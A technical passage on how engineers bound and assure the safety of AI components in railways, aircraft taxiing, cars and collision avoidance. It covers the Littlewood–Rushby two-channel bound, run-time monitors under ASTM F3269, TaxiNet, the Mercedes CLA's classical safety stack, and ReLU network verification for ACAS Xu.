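Elektra does not depend on the safety bag alone, either. A rule missing from the safety bag causes danger only when the ordinary channel also proposes a command that the rule would have blocked. How much the safety bag reduces the risk depends on how likely the two channels are to fail together.

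### How much a simple checker adds

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied this problem in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, after one of them had worked on the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of Sizewell B's two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim they contain no faults, and was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The second is much simpler and does not use software to do its job.

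Experiments have shown that two ordinary programs do not fail independently, even if separate teams wrote them. Some demands are harder than others, and a demand that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too. If each program fails once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two figures to predict that both will fail once in a million is therefore wrong. The correct formula adds a covariance term for how far the same demands are difficult for both programs, but engineers usually cannot estimate that term.

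Littlewood and Rushby avoid it by using the possibility that the second channel is perfect, meaning that it will never fail dangerously however long it runs. Channel A is complex, and *p*A is the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Channel B is so simple that it might be perfect, and *p*B is the probability that it is not.

The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect channel B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails on this demand and that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault somewhere is a fixed property of B and gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

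P(system fails on a demand) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

With 10⁻³ for channel A and 10⁻² for channel B, the bound is 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

The second number means that the assessors are 99% confident that the checker has no dangerous fault at all, not that the checker misses one dangerous output in 100. If they are right, the system never fails dangerously, but if they are wrong, it may do so as often as once in 1,000 demands, and every copy of the checker will have the same fault. The bound of 10⁻⁵ is the average of these two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities.

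The calculation depends on four assumptions. Each channel must be able to reach the safe state by itself, as in Elektra, where either channel can keep a signal red. The assessors must have measured *p*A under realistic conditions, with each kind of case occurring as often as it does in operation. "Perfect" must be judged against real dangers, not just the written specification, because a checker can follow a faulty specification exactly. The channels must not share a source of failure, such as a sensor or a misunderstanding of what is dangerous.

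Nobody can rule out shared weaknesses completely, so Littlewood and Rushby add a probability for them. They suggest 10⁻⁵, which is also the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for such claims. This brings the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is within the SIL 4 range for functions that act on demand. Better channels would hardly lower the total. If both probabilities were 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the shared term would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

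A neural network could serve as channel A, because testing can measure *p*A without anyone understanding how the channel works. A network that fails once in 100 demands, combined with a checker that has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, gives the same product of 10⁻⁵. The weakness of this approach is that it needs realistic tests. If out-of-distribution inputs are more common on the road or runway than in the test set, the measured *p*A is too low.

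A neural network could not serve as channel B, since nobody can credibly claim that it will never fail. The bound therefore does not apply to two learned channels that back each other up.

### Run-time assurance under ASTM F3269

Blocking a command is enough for a railway signal. An aircraft whose computer has just had its steering command blocked still needs to be steered. ASTM F3269, a standard practice from the standards body ASTM International, deals with this by adding a backup. Its 2017 version covers unmanned aircraft with "complex functions", which include AI. The architecture works as follows:

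1. The complex function reads its sensors and issues a command.
2. A safety monitor, which engineers can verify by established methods, estimates the state of the aircraft and compares it with fixed limits.
3. While the aircraft is safely inside the limits, a switch passes on the complex function's command.
4. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, the switch hands control to a simpler recovery function, or the monitor triggers a safe state.
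5. If the design allows it, the complex function gets control back once the danger has passed.

According to Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, such monitors are commercially attractive because they could let a manufacturer keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again. The standard's developers want the US aviation regulator to accept this arrangement, which would allow a learned component to be retrained.

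The safety requirements then move from the AI to the parts around it. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from level E up to level A. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical arrangement in which the monitor meets level A and the complex function only level C. The paper points out that a monitor that only blocks bad output suits systems where losing the function does little harm. If the aircraft needs the function to continue, the backup must meet demanding requirements too. The paper also doubts that simple range checks are enough for AI, because an output can be in the normal range and still be wrong for the situation.

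Littlewood and Rushby extended their bound to monitored systems, which run continuously rather than on demand. The rate of dangerous failures is at most the failure rate of the complex function multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for parts that the two share. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and the monitor has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. Ignoring shared parts, the bound is 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

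For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. With the same monitor, the network could make no more than one dangerous error in a million hours. A checker lowers the reliability required of an AI component, but it does not make a poor component good enough for every use. The formula also leaves out the backup, since Littlewood and Rushby assume that some larger system responds properly to the monitor's alarm. If a recovery function has to take over, its failures add to the overall failure rate.

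### TaxiNet and its monitors

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet is a better test of a checker around a learned component than Elektra. It steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using a camera on the wing. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller turns these two estimates into steering commands, so the AI handles only the perception. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

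The monitor has little time to correct a mistake. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, with a sideways speed equal to its forward speed times the sine of the heading error. At a heading error of 10 degrees, an aircraft that starts on the centreline drifts sideways by about 0.87 metres every second and would break Boeing's limit in about 1.7 seconds. Acting then would be too late, so the monitor has to predict where the aircraft will be by the time it has stopped.

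Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, built a run-time assurance system around the taxiing network for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The design follows ASTM F3269 and uses four monitors.

| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Works out the distance from the centreline by adding up velocity measurements | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the line in the camera image by conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
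| Inertial | Adds up acceleration measurements, starting from the best GPS or vision estimate | When neither of the other two is available |
| Network confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To allow recovery after a temporary intervention |

A selector continually picks the monitor with the most reliable estimate. A second program, the contingency manager, uses that estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, and orders it to continue normally, slow down or halt. The team generated both programs, along with proofs of their correctness, from formal specifications. The proofs cover the programs' decisions but not the accuracy of the measurements.

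To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* fairly describes the result as a demonstration of how such techniques could be used, since it shows individual runs but doesn't report what proportion of dangerous errors the monitors caught or how often they stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. The team also chose a defect that favoured the preferred monitor, because lighting that causes the network to make errors does not affect GPS.

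### Later analyses of the taxiing network

Researchers have since used TaxiNet as a benchmark, but the name covers several different networks. The one in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a network of 24 layers. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses a tiny network, with 32 units in three hidden layers, and camera images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels, partly so that a verification program could analyse the network more quickly. A result for this tiny network is weak evidence about the one with two million parameters.

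*Formal Analysis and Redesign* describes experiments by Berkeley researchers on a network supplied by Boeing. Boeing did not at first reveal which images it had used for training, which put the researchers in a position much like a regulator's. They varied the aircraft's starting position, its direction and the time of day in a flight simulator. They also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but dropped it because it had almost no effect. Boeing later disclosed the training settings, and the researchers trained their own version and repeated the experiments.

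Other studies moved from single images to the behaviour of the whole aircraft. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers* set out to prove that the aircraft would never leave the runway and that the controller would guide it back towards the centre. Since nobody can list every possible camera image, the researchers used a generative model, a second network that produces artificial runway images. Such a proof covers only the images that the second network can produce, and a real camera may record others.

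*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaced the camera and network with a table that gives, for each true position of the aircraft, the probability of each estimate the network might produce. Researchers can then use the resulting model, a Markov chain, to calculate how likely a series of errors is to carry the aircraft too far from the line. *Assumption Generation* removed the network altogether and worked out what estimates any perception component would have to deliver for the rest of the system to be safe. Engineers can use such a result as a specification, which learned components otherwise lack.

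*SAVER* (2024) gives the clearest numerical result. It analysed a case in which the aircraft started 5 metres to one side of the centreline, pointing 10 degrees off course, with random noise added to every pixel of the image. The aircraft had 100 metres, or 20 seconds, to get within 1 metre of the line. The analysis showed that its probability of doing so was below 90%. The noise was artificial and the starting position was poor, so this is not an estimate of how often TaxiNet would fail at an airport. But even a 90% success rate would be far below what safety standards require.

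More recent work returns to monitoring. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) combined statistical analysis with a run-time monitor, with the aim of meeting the European aviation regulator's objectives for machine learning. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tested a "shield", a checker that removes unsafe actions before the controller can choose them. The method uses the network's past errors to calculate a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield then allows only actions that are safe for every position in the set.

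This checker has the advantage of needing no GPS, but its probabilities hold only if the images in use resemble those on which the researchers measured the errors. A network that had seen only morning images could be badly wrong in the afternoon, and the checker's set of possible positions could then also be wrong. The tests were also less realistic than in the earlier work, because they used a small simulated robot in place of the aircraft. The researchers collected 5,500 images by placing the robot at random on a simulated taxiway.

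### Independent information

A monitor can catch the network's errors only if it has another way to determine the aircraft's position. GPS provides this in the Collins design, but the four monitors are not fully independent. The GPS monitor adds up velocities, so small errors accumulate until the vision monitor resets it. The inertial monitor starts from a GPS or vision estimate. The vision monitor may use the same camera as the network. If a dirty lens or low sun caused errors in both the network and the vision monitor, the wrong position could pass to the GPS and inertial monitors. Littlewood and Rushby add a separate term for this sort of shared weakness.

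Although GPS can already locate the aircraft, the neural network is still needed because its task requires more accuracy than the monitor's. The network has to follow the centreline to within 1.5 metres, while the monitor only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement, and a less accurate estimate can be enough for that.

The accuracy still matters because it determines when the monitor must intervene. Suppose the wheels have 8 metres of pavement on either side of the centreline and the aircraft may drift another 2 metres while stopping. If the monitor's estimate can be wrong by 3 metres, it must intervene at a measured deviation of 3 metres. If the estimate can be wrong by only 1 metre, it can wait until the measured deviation reaches 5 metres. A less accurate monitor is just as safe if its limits allow for the error, but it will stop the aircraft more often when nothing is wrong.

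### The cost of false alarms

Cofer's team set two goals, to keep the aircraft on the pavement and to avoid unnecessary stops, because an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in the way of one that is landing. The order to slow down serves both goals. At half the speed, the aircraft drifts sideways half as fast and needs about a quarter of the distance to brake. While it slows, the network may get a clearer image and the monitor's own estimate may improve, so the aircraft can continue without stopping.

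False alarms can be more dangerous in the air. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went through a series of stalls in May 1997. A monitor in the aircraft classified any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as implausible. The aircraft was rolling that fast, but the monitor attributed the readings to a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The pilots' instrument displays then went blank for a time while they were struggling to recover from the stalls.

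The monitor did exactly what its designers had specified, but its rule was wrong for an aircraft in a stall. A mathematical proof that the monitor followed its rule would not have helped. Nor would a very small *p*B, because *p*B measures faults in the checker and not how well its rule matches reality.

Designers who try too hard to prevent false alarms can suppress real warnings. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not get its commands to the pumps. An independent device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. Uber had a similar motive for the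 one-second delay before braking in Tempe.

For the A340, they suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among all the tanks, rather than the level in the engine tanks. A low level in the engine tanks appears late and is a poor sign that the fuel system has failed. An unusual distribution would have appeared much earlier in the flight and was unlikely to cause false alarms. They also calculate how reliable a monitor has to be. If a false alarm only sends the pilots to a checklist, a chance of one in 1,000 that the monitor is imperfect may be acceptable. If a false alarm can cause serious harm, the assessors may need to reduce that chance to one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

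### Hazards that a conventional monitor cannot detect

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call safety bags and similar monitors a "potentially generic" way to use advanced AI safely. The taxiing demonstration supports this for dangers that conventional instruments can measure. A runway does not move, its position is in a database, and GPS can locate the aircraft relative to it. The same is true of altitude limits and borders that a drone must not cross. Other aircraft move, but many broadcast their position. Cofer's team chose collision avoidance as its next problem.

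Pedestrians are not listed in any database and do not broadcast a signal. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that it is difficult to build a guard for a self-driving car without using AI to perceive other road users. They do not go as far as some engineers, who argue that AI need never be safety-critical. They propose layers of guards, in which the first may use some AI, simpler systems guard it, and the last is entirely conventional.

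Such layers help only with hazards that the last one can detect, unless the developers can also show that the AI in the earlier layers is reliable. A conventional radar check may detect an object but be unable to tell a person in the road from a metal sign above it. Braking for both would cause the false alarms that carmakers fear, while ignoring both would leave the pedestrian's safety dependent on the AI.

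## The proposal to keep AI out of the safety function

Engineers who cannot show that an AI component is safe enough for a safety function can give that function to something other than AI. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of the Institute for Energy Technology in Norway, argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that engineers should try this first. They read the survey by Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues as evidence that researchers concentrate on making AI safe enough to manage safety. They doubt that this approach will be of much practical use, and fear that it will lead engineers to choose weaker AI than they could have used.

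### What it costs to make the AI itself safe

Testing alone cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that safety functions need. Developers who want to rely on an AI component must therefore understand or control some of its inner workings, or restrict what it can do. Winther and Fredriksen think each of these measures makes the AI less useful.

Developers can choose a type of AI they know how to analyse, but this makes it hard to use machine learning. They can make the model obey rules during training, but they then have to find all the necessary rules, and cautious rules may prevent the model from learning the best behaviour. They can also add a monitor that checks each output while the system runs and discards any it rejects. Some of the discarded outputs will be better than anything a conventional program would have produced, so the monitor limits the AI's performance.

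Winther and Fredriksen base their alternative on the observation that people usually want AI for purposes other than safety. They give the example of a car whose cameras and image analysis support adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. They count only the last two as safety functions. If the cruise control misjudges a gap, collision avoidance stops the car, so carmakers can use AI for smoother cruise control without having to prove the AI safe.

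The blind-spot warning is a weaker example, because a driver who has learned to trust it may change lanes without looking, and collision avoidance that monitors only the road ahead will not help.

They then propose to build both safety functions without AI. For lane assist, a cable under the road surface could emit a signal for the car to follow, much as simple robots follow a painted line. This could work for a bus route or a factory yard, but a public road network would need an enormous amount of cable. For collision avoidance, they propose lidar or radar with simple rules.

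If these functions work, an AI mistake makes the car brake or the plant shut down unnecessarily. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem. It is still unwelcome, but it usually requires much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem.

### Adding AI to a plant with an independent safety function

Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to upgrade an existing system with AI. In the easier one, the system already has a safety function that works independently of its normal controls, as a nuclear power station does. Engineers add an AI controller and a monitor, and keep the old control logic. Each time the system reads its sensors and sends commands, the monitor selects whether the AI or the old logic controls the system in the next cycle.

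The monitor checks the state of the plant, not the AI's commands. Many processes change slowly enough for the monitor to wait and measure a command's effect. This gives the AI more freedom than checking each output would, because the monitor does not have to determine whether an unusual command is a mistake.

Suppose a chemical reactor normally runs at 180 °C and its safety function shuts it down at 220 °C. The monitor could return control to the old logic at 200 °C. If the monitor failed, the shutdown would still work, so the monitor mainly serves to prevent needless shutdowns. According to Winther and Fredriksen, the engineers only have to show that the AI and the monitor cannot affect the safety function, for instance through a shared computer or valve.

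But a safety function sometimes fails, so it also matters how often the plant needs it. If a shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands and the old controller lets the reactor overheat once a year, the plant will have an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the AI lets it overheat every week, the interval falls to about 19 years, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. The monitor is there to prevent this, but the plant's safety then depends partly on the monitor. A complete safety argument would need a limit on how often the AI may trigger the shutdown.

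### When safety depends on the old control logic

The harder upgrade concerns a system with no separate safety function, where the old control logic keeps the process safe as part of its normal work. Engineers again add an AI controller and a monitor, but the monitor and the old logic now have to ensure safety between them. This is a form of run-time assurance. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that the engineers must support:

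1. The monitor detects that the system has left its defined bounds, and hands control to the old logic before the system becomes unsafe.
2. The old logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old logic from doing so.

The second claim is harder to support than it might seem from the old logic's service record. Before the upgrade, the old logic dealt mostly with situations that had developed under its control. As a backup, it takes over only after something has gone wrong, perhaps in a state it would never have reached on its own. Winther and Fredriksen accept that engineers would have to show that the old logic is still safe in this role.

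The third claim is familiar from other safety systems, but developers can still get it wrong, as Uber did when it switched off Volvo's emergency brake in its test cars.

For the first two claims, Winther and Fredriksen suggest control barrier functions, which assign a number to each state of the system. The number is zero or higher only in safe states. If engineers can show that the backup always has a command that keeps the number from falling below zero, the system will stay safe. The method needs an accurate model of how the system moves, and enough time to switch. Winther and Fredriksen therefore say this kind of upgrade depends on how fast the system can change state.

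### AI that keeps learning

Winther and Fredriksen want to let the AI continue learning in operation through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Learning normally undermines a safety case because earlier test results may not apply once the model has changed. But if the safety case treats the AI as a black box that might issue any command, it needs no evidence about the model, and the evidence about the monitor and the backup stays valid however much the model changes.

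In return for this freedom, the designers give up any credit for the AI's own reliability. A network that keeps changing has no reliable failure rate to use in Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel bound. The cautious assumption is that the network might fail every time, so a checker with a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect gives a bound of only 10⁻³.

The proposal also permits more than TR 5469, which allows learning in operation only at usage level D. An AI controller that can drive a reactor towards its shutdown limit would be at level C, because it changes how often the safety function has to act.

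### A braking rule without AI

A car is a hard case for this approach because it changes state quickly, but the basic calculation is simple. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h, its brakes respond after 0.1 seconds, and it then slows by 6 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is:

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 14 × 0.1 + 14²/(2 × 6) = 1.4 + 16.3 ≈ 17.7 metres

Lidar can measure the distance to an object ahead without identifying it, so a few lines of ordinary code could apply the brakes whenever a stationary object in the car's path comes within 17.7 metres, plus a margin for measurement error.

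The same example shows how a control barrier function works. Let h be the distance to the object minus v²/(2a), the distance the car covers under full braking. At a steady 14 m/s, h falls by 14 metres every second. Under full braking, the remaining distance and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. If full braking takes effect when h is 2 metres, the car will stop 2 metres short of the object.

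This proof depends on the braking figure. On a slippery road where the car can slow by only 3 m/s every second, it needs about 34 metres to stop, so a rule set for 17.7 metres would act far too late. A proof also cannot prevent a collision when an object appears inside the stopping distance. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, the car will hit them at about 9.6 m/s, although full braking will have removed roughly half of its energy.

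### What the rule would have to recognise

The rule covers objects already in the car's path, but pedestrians usually enter the path from the side. At 14 m/s, the car covers 17.7 metres in about 1.3 seconds, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers nearly 1.8 metres. So the car could pass the last point where it can stop while the person is still nearly 1.8 metres outside its path.

To protect that person, the rule would have to cover a strip 1.8 metres wide on each side. On a city street, this strip contains parked cars, lamp posts and people waiting on the pavement. The rule could exclude anything that isn't moving, but someone waiting at the kerb can start to walk at any moment. A human driver would look for signs that the person is about to cross, but such signs are hard to write into a rule.

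Harmless objects directly ahead cause a similar problem. A lidar can detect a drifting plastic bag, but driving through the bag is safer than stopping suddenly in front of a lorry. Suppose a car and the lorry behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s on a motorway. If the car brakes at 6 m/s², and the lorry driver takes a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the lorry needs a gap of about 35 metres to avoid hitting the car. With a smaller gap, a false alarm would cause a collision, making it a safety problem again rather than just a reliability problem.

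Bloomfield and Rushby add that forward collisions are only part of the danger. They cite research that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions. But they note that the number of accident types may matter less in the last second, when a car can do little except brake or swerve. A small set of emergency functions might then be enough, if its developers could show that it always chose the right response.

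Lidar or radar with simple rules can prevent many collisions, but this does not make it sufficient for a self-driving car. Winther and Fredriksen describe their car example as simplified, and they concede elsewhere that capable AI is sometimes "the only realistic option", giving autonomous driving as an example. They write that "we are stuck" if developers then cannot produce the necessary evidence about the AI. Their approach suits slow processes with measurable limits much better than city traffic.

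### Guards that use learned perception

Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer conventional safeguards, but they discuss in more detail what to do when these are too crude. They divide a self-driving system into perception, which builds a model of the surroundings, and action, which uses that model to decide what the car does. Conventional software can check a planned action against the model fairly easily. But if perception has missed a pedestrian, she won't be in the model, and the check will approve a plan to drive into her.

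They compare eight arrangements. A guard is "assured" if engineers can justify strong confidence in it by established methods.

| Arrangement | Bloomfield and Rushby's assessment |
|---|---|
| AI perception and action, no guard | Unassured |
| A conventional backup with its own simple sensing | Assured, but possibly too crude for a self-driving car |
| A conventional guard that checks actions against the AI's model | Not assurable, because the model may be wrong |
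| A conventional backup plus a guard that uses the AI's model | Assured by the backup, which has to act less often |
| A guard that uses a separate model built by different AI | Not assurable, because the guard's model may be the wrong one |
| Two different AI perception systems that build one shared model, with a guard on actions | Weakly assured |
| Two AI perception systems, a guard on actions and a conventional backup | Assured by the backup, with some evidence that it will seldom have to act |
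| Two AI perception systems, a guard on actions and several specialised backups | Assured by the backups, with fewer false alarms and gentler interventions |

Designers can sometimes avoid the harder arrangements by changing the task. A shuttle bus with its own track, for example, does not need AI to recognise other traffic.

For cars on ordinary roads, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defence in depth, which they illustrate with a nuclear power plant. The control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard. The limitation system is still useful because it helps avoid emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

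In their example for a car, the main AI detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple backup would register only an obstruction and brake hard. A separate safety system that also uses AI could register the obstruction earlier and change lanes, so the backup would not have to act. If this works often enough, designers can make the backup cautious without causing constant emergency stops. However, it works only for obstacles the car can steer around, which excludes an overhead sign that spans every lane.

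Bloomfield and Rushby think that diversity, the use of differently designed systems, helps with perception too. They decline to quantify the benefit because, as with ordinary programs, the same cases can be hard for every system. They mention an accident in San Francisco in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving car, and they doubt that any training set would have included such a case. Developers also seem to keep finding such rare situations as they collect more data.

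They would rather combine the different perception systems in one model than keep two models that may disagree. Their preferred design uses the model to predict what the sensors should register next, and corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the mismatch triggers a slower process, which might infer that an undetected vehicle is blocking the view and move the car to another lane as a precaution. The design can still miss a vehicle, because software that cannot detect white lorries against clouds will neither predict nor detect one, and so will find no mismatch. Using different types of sensor would reduce this danger.

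Their last proposal is to divide the operational design domain into much smaller ones, which they call micro-ODDs, and to build a conventional backup for each. Forward-looking radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic. On a motorway, the backup could use a camera and image processing without AI to look further ahead, and could slow the car instead of braking hard. Another component would have to recognise the current situation and select the right backup. It would need to be as trustworthy as the backups, although Bloomfield and Rushby consider its task fairly simple.

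### A conventional stack in the Mercedes CLA

The Mercedes-Benz CLA is a production car with a design of this general kind. Its city driving system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, runs on software that NVIDIA developed with Mercedes-Benz. NVIDIA describes two stacks, or complete sets of driving software. In the end-to-end AI stack, which handles the core driving, one large model turns sensor data directly into a planned path. A "parallel classical safety stack" runs beside it.

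The most detailed public account comes from Xinzhou Wu, NVIDIA's head of automotive, in The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). He said that the classical stack runs inside the car and checks every path that the AI model proposes, many times a second. Engineers can verify its separate components under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with another NVIDIA manager, gives the example of a right turn at a red light. The AI model might see a gap in traffic and plan the turn, but the classical stack would block it where a sign forbids it.

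NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described the arrangement differently, according to TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia’s Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). He said a "policy and safety evaluator" switches to the simpler stack when confidence is low. The two accounts may describe parts of the same mechanism, but a check on every path can catch mistakes the AI model is confident about, which a switch that depends on the model's own confidence cannot.

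NVIDIA calls the classical stack a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", so it apparently does not depend on the AI model to detect other road users. It is unclear from NVIDIA's public descriptions whether the stack's perception uses neural networks of its own, but systems that recognise pedestrians by camera normally do. If this one does, the arrangement resembles the guard with a separate AI-built model, which Bloomfield and Rushby do not consider assurable.

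Speed may be another limitation. Wu said that the AI model responds within 100 milliseconds, while classical stacks usually take several hundred. In the braking example, a 0.3-second delay would lengthen the stopping distance from 17.7 to 20.5 metres. Wu did not say how long the CLA's safety check takes.

Outside assessments cover either parts of the system or the car as a whole. The CLA was the Best Performer of 2025 among the 49 models tested that year by Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-test programme. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani, a vice president at NVIDIA, attributes this partly to the driving software. But the rating combines crash protection with standard features such as emergency braking, so it does not isolate the effect of running two stacks. Kani also reports that the operating system conforms to ASIL D, but this does not ensure that the software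 running on it will recognise a cyclist. According to Kani, the testing company TÜV Rheinland also assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronics.

When test-driven in Berlin, the car coped with cargo bikes, roadworks and manoeuvring lorries without the driver having to take over, but La Rocco, in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin*, reports that it once turned right so briskly that a cyclist had to swerve around it. The classical stack either did not detect this conflict or accepted the turn. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, reports some hesitation and unnecessary braking during a 45-minute drive in San Francisco, and the driver had to take over at a construction site. These drives were short, at least one had a company engineer in the passenger seat, and there were far too few of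 them to estimate how often the system makes a dangerous mistake.

Neither company appears to have published the figures that would answer the question, such as how often the classical stack overrides the AI model, how many of those overrides are false alarms, and how many dangerous paths the stack lets through. Experience from China will not provide these figures, because NVIDIA's work for Mercedes excludes that market, according to 42HOW's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?*. Data from other countries should follow. Mercedes planned to start an early-access programme in California in December 2026. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Germany's vehicle authority approved the system in November, and selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich were also due to get it in December.

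The CLA's system is at level 2 of the automation scale, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Even good results would therefore not show that the two stacks can manage safety without a driver's supervision. Wu said that NVIDIA will use the same two-stack design for level 4 cars, which must be able to stop safely without a driver's help. He expects those cars to need lidar and a full set of redundant sensors, while the current CLA uses cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors.

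## Proving properties of a neural network: aircraft collision avoidance

If developers cannot offload safety management, the strongest evidence they could offer is a mathematical proof that the AI component never gives a dangerous output. Researchers have worked on such proofs since at least 2017 with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. It uses sensor data about a nearby aircraft, called the intruder, to decide whether and how sharply the drone should turn.

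### From a decision table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu began as a large table that gives the best action for each situation. Its designers computed the table in advance with an optimisation method that weighs the risk of a collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table's decisions, and later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones that answer faster and together need less than 3 MB.

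The system uses seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The last two determine which of 45 networks the system uses, one for each combination of nine time values and five possible previous advisories. The other five are the network's inputs. Each network has 300 units in six layers and calculates a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

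A table has a limited number of entries, but the networks also give answers for every situation in between. Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that such tests cannot rule out a wrong answer between the tested situations.

### A safety property as a question about numbers

If an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the system should never report that the drone is clear of conflict. Katz and colleagues expressed this situation as limits on the five inputs.

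| Input | Limits |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the drone's | At least 3.10 radians, or within about 2.4 degrees of the opposite direction |
| Drone's speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

The condition on the output is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, searches for inputs within these limits that give "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any of the other four. If it finds some, engineers can run the network on them and see the mistake. If it proves that there are none, the property holds for every combination of inputs within the limits, including those that nobody would have thought to test.

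### Splitting each unit into two cases

Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, using weights fixed in training. It then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. The kink at zero makes the network hard to analyse, but the unit is linear on either side of it. If a verifier assumes whether each unit's sum is positive or negative, the whole network becomes a set of linear equations, which computers can solve quickly.

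A network with one input *x* and two ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = max(0, *x*)

h₂ = max(0, −*x*)

y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 1 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Looking at each unit separately is not enough. Each can reach 1, so this only shows that y is at most 2. It ignores the fact that the two units cannot both reach 1 for the same input. The verifier therefore splits h₁ into its two cases:

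1. If *x* is zero or more, h₁ equals *x*. The sum in the second unit is then zero or less, so h₂ is 0 and y equals *x*, which is at most 1.
2. If *x* is zero or less, h₁ is 0, h₂ equals −*x*, and y equals −*x*, which is again at most 1.

Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. If the limit on y were 0.8, the first case would produce a counterexample such as *x* = 0.9.

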